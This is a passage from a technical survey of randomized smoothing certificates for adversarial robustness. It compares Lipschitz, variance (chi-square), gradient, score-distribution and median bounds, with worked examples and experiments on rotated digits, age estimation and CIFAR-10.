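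These designs also exclude the standard transformer. Its attention layers multiply the input by weights that depend on the input, so the slope grows without limit as the input grows, and no finite L exists. Researchers have built attention layers with a finite constant, but Delattre and Cao note that the known bounds increase with input length and are useless for the thousands of tokens that language models process. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer through its Lipschitz constant at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

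## Movement bounds that use the variance or the distribution of outputs, 2020 to 2026

A defender who cannot compute a useful Lipschitz constant for the base model can still bound the movement using the variance C of the model's noisy outputs. Measuring the change in the noise distribution with the chi-square divergence instead of the relative entropy gives a valid bound. The ReLU max(z − 3, 0) is a counterexample to the simple candidate √C‖δ‖/σ.

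### The chi-square bound

As before, P and Q are the distributions of the noisy copies at x and at x + δ, with densities p and q. The movement is an average under P:

g(x + δ) − g(x) = E_P[(f − g(x))(q/p − 1)].

Subtracting g(x) from f changes nothing here, because q/p − 1 has mean zero under P. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right side is at most the product of the root mean squares of the two factors. The first is √C. The square of the second is the chi-square divergence,

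χ²(Q‖P) = E_P(q/p − 1)² = E_P(q/p)² − 1.

For the two Gaussians, q/p = exp(δ·e/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)). Squaring this and averaging over the noise gives exp(‖δ‖²/σ²), and so

|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ √C · √(exp(‖δ‖²/σ²) − 1).

The right side is close to √C‖δ‖/σ for small changes and grows much faster for large ones. If we shift the ReLU's input by 2, with σ = 1, the bound is 0.104 and the true movement is 0.083. The bound requires only a finite variance, with no slope limit, range or tail assumption. The divergence is the same in both directions, so the defender can use the variance at the received input.

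Zhang and Frank reach this bound by searching for the base model with variance C whose smoothed output moves the most. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also identifies that model, since equality holds when f − g(x) is proportional to q/p − 1. The worst output therefore rises exponentially in the direction of δ. Because such a function exists for every C, no smaller bound holds for all base models with that variance. Setting the bound equal to the tolerance ε gives the certified radius

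R = σ√(ln(1 + ε²/C)).

Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues had already used the variance this way for classifiers in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022). If the winning class has a mean score of μ, its score stays above one half as long as E_P(q/p)² is below 1 + (μ − ½)²/C. With Gaussian noise, this condition gives the radius above with ε = μ − ½.

Using the variance makes certificates faster to compute for binary data, where the noise flips each bit with a probability that can differ between parts of the input. Earlier certificates for such noise take time exponential in the number of different probabilities. With the variance, the computation takes linear time, because E_P(q/p)² is a product with one factor for each bit the adversary changes. If the noise flips every bit with probability 0.3, each factor is 1.76. For a mean score of 0.9 with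 a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit on the product is 5, so the certificate covers any two changed bits (1.76² ≈ 3.1) but not three (1.76³ ≈ 5.5).

Schuchardt and colleagues tested this on a citation network. They divided its nodes into five clusters and used one noise distribution for each cluster's predictions, with less noise on the most relevant parts of the network. This gave both higher accuracy and larger certified radii than uniform noise. They report that the gain came from the smoothing scheme as well as the variance certificate.

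For plain votes, the variance bound is a poor choice because it certifies a smaller radius than the exact bound. At a vote share of 0.9, the variance is 0.09 and the certified radius is 1.01σ, while the exact radius is 1.28σ. At 0.999, the radii are 2.35σ and 3.09σ. The variance bound is looser because it must also hold for outputs that grow exponentially, which votes cannot do.

### Where the variance and Lipschitz bounds cross

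Suppose a base model has Lipschitz constant L = 4, and its outputs at noise level σ = 0.25 have a standard deviation of √C = 0.25. For a tolerance ε, the Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius of ε/L. At ε = 0.5 this radius is 0.125, and the variance gives a larger one, 0.317. At ε = 3 the Lipschitz radius is larger, at 0.75 compared with 0.56. The two bounds on the movement both equal 2.06 at a change of length 2.06σ, or about 0.51.

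The variance bound is loose for large changes because a small variance still allows rare large outputs, and a large shift can make them much more likely. At ‖δ‖ = 3σ, the variance bound is 22.5 and the Lipschitz bound is 3. In the worst case for the variance bound, most of the movement comes from points about 6σ from x, where the base model's output is around 2,000. Noise at x goes that far in the direction of δ only about once in a billion draws, so these outputs are consistent with a standard deviation of 0.25. The same points are only 3σ from x + δ, so noise there reaches them far more often. A function with L = 4 cannot behave like this, since its output can change by at most 6 between x and a point 6σ away.

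The crossing point depends only on the ratio of √C to Lσ. If the ratio is 1, as for a linear function, the variance bound is never smaller. The bounds cross at 1.5σ if the ratio is one half and at 3.4σ if it is one hundredth. Even when the variance is tiny, the variance bound therefore cannot certify changes much longer than a few multiples of σ unless the tolerance is large.

A defender who knows both the variance and the Lipschitz constant L can get a tighter bound than the smaller of the two bounds by splitting the path from x to x + δ, using the variance bound for the first part and the Lipschitz constant for the rest. The best place to switch is where the variance bound starts to rise more steeply than L. In the example, this is at a distance of 0.349, where the variance bound is 0.614. For tolerances ε above 0.614, the certified radius is 0.349 + (ε − 0.614)/4.

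| Tolerance ε | Lipschitz constant | Variance | Variance, then Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.68 | 2.70 |

### Adding the slope of the smoothed output

The variance is the same whether the output varies along δ or perpendicular to it. Zhang and Frank therefore also use the gradient of the smoothed output, G = ∇g(x), which Stein's lemma expresses in terms of the same noisy outputs.

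Their bound follows from splitting f into a linear part and a remainder, f(x + e) = g(x) + G·e + h(e). By Stein's lemma, h is uncorrelated with every coordinate of the noise. The linear part has variance σ²‖G‖², which leaves C − σ²‖G‖² for h. The density ratio splits in the same way. Its linear part δ·e/σ² has variance ‖δ‖²/σ², and the rest has variance exp(‖δ‖²/σ²) − 1 − ‖δ‖²/σ². In the formula for the movement, the two linear parts contribute G·δ, the mixed terms vanish, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds what remains:

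|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ ‖G‖‖δ‖ + √(C − σ²‖G‖²) · √(exp(‖δ‖²/σ²) − 1 − ‖δ‖²/σ²).

For a linear function, the second term is zero and the bound is exact. In general the radius has no closed form, but the bound increases with ‖δ‖, so one can find the radius by bisection.

In the example with σ = √C = 0.25, the slope ‖G‖ can be at most √C/σ = 1. For a tolerance of 0.5, a slope of 1 means that f is linear, and the radius rises from 0.317 to 0.5. A slope of zero gives a radius of 0.348, a slope of 0.63 gives no improvement over 0.317, and a slope of 0.9 gives 0.336. The radius can fall and then rise as the slope grows, so if the defender knows the slope only within an interval, the certificate has to use the smallest radius for any slope in that interval.

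A small slope tightens the bound most when the change δ is small compared with σ. At ‖δ‖ = 0.28σ, the variance bound multiplies the standard deviation by 0.29. A slope of zero reduces that factor to 0.056.

*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much knowing the slope can add to the exact radius for classifiers. Without the slope, the worst base model predicts the winning class on a half-space. If the slope is smaller than the half-space would produce, the worst base model predicts the winning class only between two parallel planes. At a slope of zero, the wrong regions on either side are equal, so only half of the wrong predictions lie in the direction of the attack. This raises the radius from 0.25σ to 0.68σ for a vote share of 0.6, from 1.28σ to 1.64σ for 0.9, and only from 2.33σ to 2.58σ for 0.99. These are the largest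 possible gains, and the paper presents them as a negative result.

### Certifying the angle of a rotated digit

In regression the slope can matter more. Zhang and Frank tested their method on a network that estimates a handwritten digit's angle of rotation from a 784-pixel image. The angle lies between −π and π, and they also used this range. With a known range, the output of the worst base model still follows the density ratio until it reaches either end of the range. They prove that the search can be limited to functions of a single variable, the position along the gradient. They solve that problem numerically, so the experiment does not test the closed formula for R.

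They certified 100 test images, ten for each digit, with a tolerance of 10 degrees (0.175 radians). For each method they tried five noise levels between 0.06 and 0.75 and kept the one with the largest mean radius. They compared against α-smoothing (Rekavandi and colleagues, 2024), which discards the largest and smallest outputs and averages the rest. Here α is the share of outputs discarded, not a risk. The α-smoothing certificate depends on how often noisy outputs fall inside an accepted interval. The last column of the table counts images whose predicted angle is within 10 degrees of the true angle and whose certified radius is at least 0.15.

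| Method | Best σ | Mean radius | Correct and certified at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, variance and range | 0.06 | 0.090 | 2% |
| Mean, variance, range and slope | 0.75 | 0.210 | 95% |
| α-smoothing | 0.06 | 0.120 | 39% |

Knowing the slope makes the mean radius 2.3 times as large, mainly because it allows much more noise. At σ = 0.75, a radius of 0.21 is only 0.28σ, and at radii this small relative to σ, knowing the slope removes most of the variance term. α-smoothing certified nothing at σ = 0.5 and above.

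The comparison with α-smoothing is less clear than it appears from the numbers, because the two methods guarantee different things. Both used a "success probability" of 0.9, but in α-smoothing this is the probability that the output at the attacked input is acceptable, while in Zhang and Frank's method it is the confidence that the estimates are good enough for the certificate to hold. That confidence leaves a risk of 0.1, which is a hundred times the usual value for classifiers.

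Zhang and Frank then searched for attacks at σ = 0.5. The search found an attack within its limit of 5 on 82 images, and these attacks were on average 3.4 times as long as the certified radius. On two images the attack was shorter than the certified radius, in one case 0.39 times as long. They attribute this to sampling error and point out that their 95% intervals allow a failure rate of 5%. But a search can miss the closest attack, so more than two certificates may have been false.

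A second test used a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph, with a tolerance of six years. All methods did best at σ = 0.75, on images with pixel values from 0 to 1. The mean radius was 2.15 with the slope, 1.65 without it and 0.82 for α-smoothing. The variance supports a radius of 1.65 only if the estimated ages typically vary by less than a year between noisy copies. The noise may be strong enough to hide the face, so that the network assigns nearly the same age to every copy. A large radius would then be little evidence that the prediction is useful.

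### What has to be estimated

A certificate needs a value of C that is rarely too low. Zhang and Frank take the sample variance V and add a margin,

V + z√((m₄ − V²)/n),

where m₄ is the average fourth power of the deviations from the sample mean and z is a quantile of the normal distribution. This is valid only in the limit of large n, as they acknowledge. They argue that it is accurate from about 10,000 copies, based on a test with one digit image, where the radius came within 5% of its large-sample value.

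As in the earlier ReLU examples, the sample can miss rare outputs. For the output max(z − 4, 0), where z is a standard normal variable, 10,000 independent samples are all zero with probability 0.73. The upper limit on the variance is then zero, so the certified radius is infinite.

If the outputs lie in a known range of width b, the inequality that Maurer and Pontil used for the empirical Bernstein bound shows that, for every n, √C is at most √V + b√(2 ln(1/α)/(n − 1)) with probability at least 1 − α. For angles, b is 2π. Suppose the sample standard deviation is 0.06 radians at σ = 0.06. Without a correction, this would certify a radius of 0.090 for a tolerance of 10 degrees. With 10,000 copies and α = 0.05, the correction adds 0.154 to the standard deviation and lowers the radius to 0.043. With a million copies, the radius is 0.082.

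A known Lipschitz constant can replace the range. As a function of all the noise, the sample standard deviation √V has Lipschitz constant at most L/√(n − 1). The concentration theorem then limits how far it falls below its own mean. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, its variance is at most L²σ²/(n − 1), and this limits how far the squared mean can lie below C. Together, with probability at least 1 − α,

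C ≤ (√V + Lσ√(2 ln(1/α)/(n − 1)))² + L²σ²/(n − 1).

In the example with L = 4 and σ = 0.25, suppose the outputs on 10,000 noisy copies have a sample standard deviation of 0.25. At a risk of 0.001, the upper limit on √C is 0.287, and the radius for a tolerance of 0.5 falls from 0.317 to 0.295. This is still more than twice the radius of 0.125 from the Lipschitz constant alone. L is therefore useful for estimating the variance from samples even when it is too large to give a good bound on the movement. Without samples, L gives only C ≤ L²σ², and the resulting radius never exceeds ε/L.

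The slope is harder to estimate than the variance. Levine and colleagues point out that the defender cannot reliably estimate it by averaging the base model's gradients over noisy copies of the input, because every copy may miss a small, steep region.

They use Stein's lemma instead. For two independent noise vectors e and e′,

‖∇g(x)‖² = E[(e·e′) f(x + e) f(x + e′)]/σ⁴.

The product e·e′ is sub-exponential, meaning its tails fall like an exponential rather than a Gaussian. For votes, the estimate from n separate pairs of copies is provably too low by more than (4/σ²)√(d ln(1/α)/n) with probability at most α. Unlike every sampling bound for the mean or the variance, this one contains the dimension d, because each pair of noise vectors adds the random errors from all d coordinates.

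For CIFAR-10 images at a risk of 0.001, it takes about 13 million pairs for the error term to fall to the largest squared slope that smoothing permits. With fewer pairs, the estimate can't improve on what the defender already knows. Even on digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, Levine and colleagues saw no significant gains below 10 million copies. They mention that Mohapatra and colleagues, who found the same certificate independently, have an estimator that needs a sample size growing only with √d. Zhang and Frank average over all pairs of copies instead of separate pairs, which also reduces the error from the many coordinates. But their interval for the slope is again valid only for large n, and the underlying theorem does not cover a slope of exactly zero.

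Levine and colleagues also proposed dipole smoothing, which uses some directional information without estimating the gradient. It runs the base model at both x + e and x − e. If the prediction is wrong at both points, a change in one direction cannot move x towards both of them. The certificate uses only the probability that both points get the winning class and the probability that only the first does, so its sampling error does not depend on the dimension d. However, the same number of model runs gives half as many independent samples, and the two confidence bounds must share the allowed failure probability. The radii improved modestly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, mostly with a million noisy copies per image and for images whose radii were small.

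### The whole distribution of scores

*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) uses the whole distribution of the outputs that the defender has already sampled, rather than just their mean and variance. It aims to certify that a class's average score stays above a chosen level, because vote counts don't show how confident the base model is. If the model predicts a class on 95% of the noisy copies, voting gives a large radius even if the score for that class is barely above one half each time.

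For scores between 0 and 1, let p_s be the probability that f(x + e) is at least s. The points where f reaches s form a set, and the exact smoothing certificate limits how much the probability of any set can fall. The average score is the integral of these probabilities over s, and so

g(x + δ) ≥ ∫₀¹ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_s) − ‖δ‖/σ) ds.

A base model whose score decreases in steps along δ attains the bound, because the same direction is then the worst for every level s. Given the exact distribution, no certificate based on the mean, the range or the variance can improve on this bound, since the distribution determines all three. For votes, the bound reduces to the exact radius.

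Kumar and colleagues illustrate the gain with a model that gives the score 0.55 on every noisy copy. The true radius is infinite, but a bound that uses only the mean certifies a radius of 0.13σ, because the same mean could come from scores of 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest.

The defender has to estimate p_s at every level. Kumar and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which guarantees with probability at least 1 − α that all the observed shares are within √(ln(2/α)/(2n)) of the true ones. With 100,000 copies and a risk α of 0.001, this margin is 0.0062, and the certified radius in the example is 1.17σ. The variance bound gives 1.69σ if the defender uses the range-based limit on C and an empirical Bernstein limit on the mean, each with risk α/2. So with a finite sample, the variance bound can give a larger radius than the bound that uses the distribution. An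 error of 0.0062 matters much more for a share near 1 than for one near one half. A defender who fixes the single level 0.55 in advance and computes a Clopper–Pearson limit for it gets about 2.5σ.

Kumar and colleagues compared the distribution bound with the mean-only bound on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the networks of Cohen and colleagues and 100,000 copies per image. The distribution bound certified clearly more images, for example at a radius of 0.25. They also found almost no relation between an image's certified radius for votes and its average score.

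Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski applied the distribution bound to prediction sets in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024). A prediction set is a list of classes that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. To keep that guarantee under attack, the defender has to include every class whose score could have been high enough before the attack. A tighter bound on how far the scores can move gives smaller sets.

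### Medians for unbounded outputs

The distribution bound requires a known range for the outputs, because a rare but very large output could change the mean by any amount. If no range is known, the defender can smooth with the median instead of the mean. Chiang, Curry and colleagues did this in *Detection as Regression* (2020) to certify object detectors, whose outputs include the coordinates of boxes.

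The argument again uses the half-space bound. If a share q of the outputs at x lie below a threshold, then a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the outputs at x + δ lie below it too. This lower bound is one half when q = Φ(‖δ‖/σ), so the median at x + δ is at most the quantile of the outputs at x at level Φ(‖δ‖/σ). By symmetry, it is at least the quantile at level Φ(−‖δ‖/σ). When ‖δ‖ = σ, these quantiles are the 84th and 16th percentiles.

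Bounding the median does not require a range, a Lipschitz constant or a finite variance. The defender only counts how many outputs fall below a threshold, so binomial confidence limits apply at every sample size. For max(z − 4, 0), 10,000 zeros produced an infinite radius for the mean. From the same zeros, the defender can certify at a risk of 0.001 that the median does not rise for any shift up to 3.2. The median actually starts to rise at a shift of 4.

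The median bound can also be tighter than the variance bound. If the outputs are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.25 at σ = 0.25, the quantiles certify a radius of 0.5 for a tolerance of 0.5. The variance certifies only 0.317, because the variance bound must hold for every distribution with that variance. But the quantile certificate covers the median, which can be far from the mean g(x) when the outputs are skewed. If a model outputs zero on 51% of the noisy copies and a million on the rest, the median is zero, but a slight shift of the input can move it to a million. The certificate reflects this possible jump because the 84th percentile of the outputs is a million.
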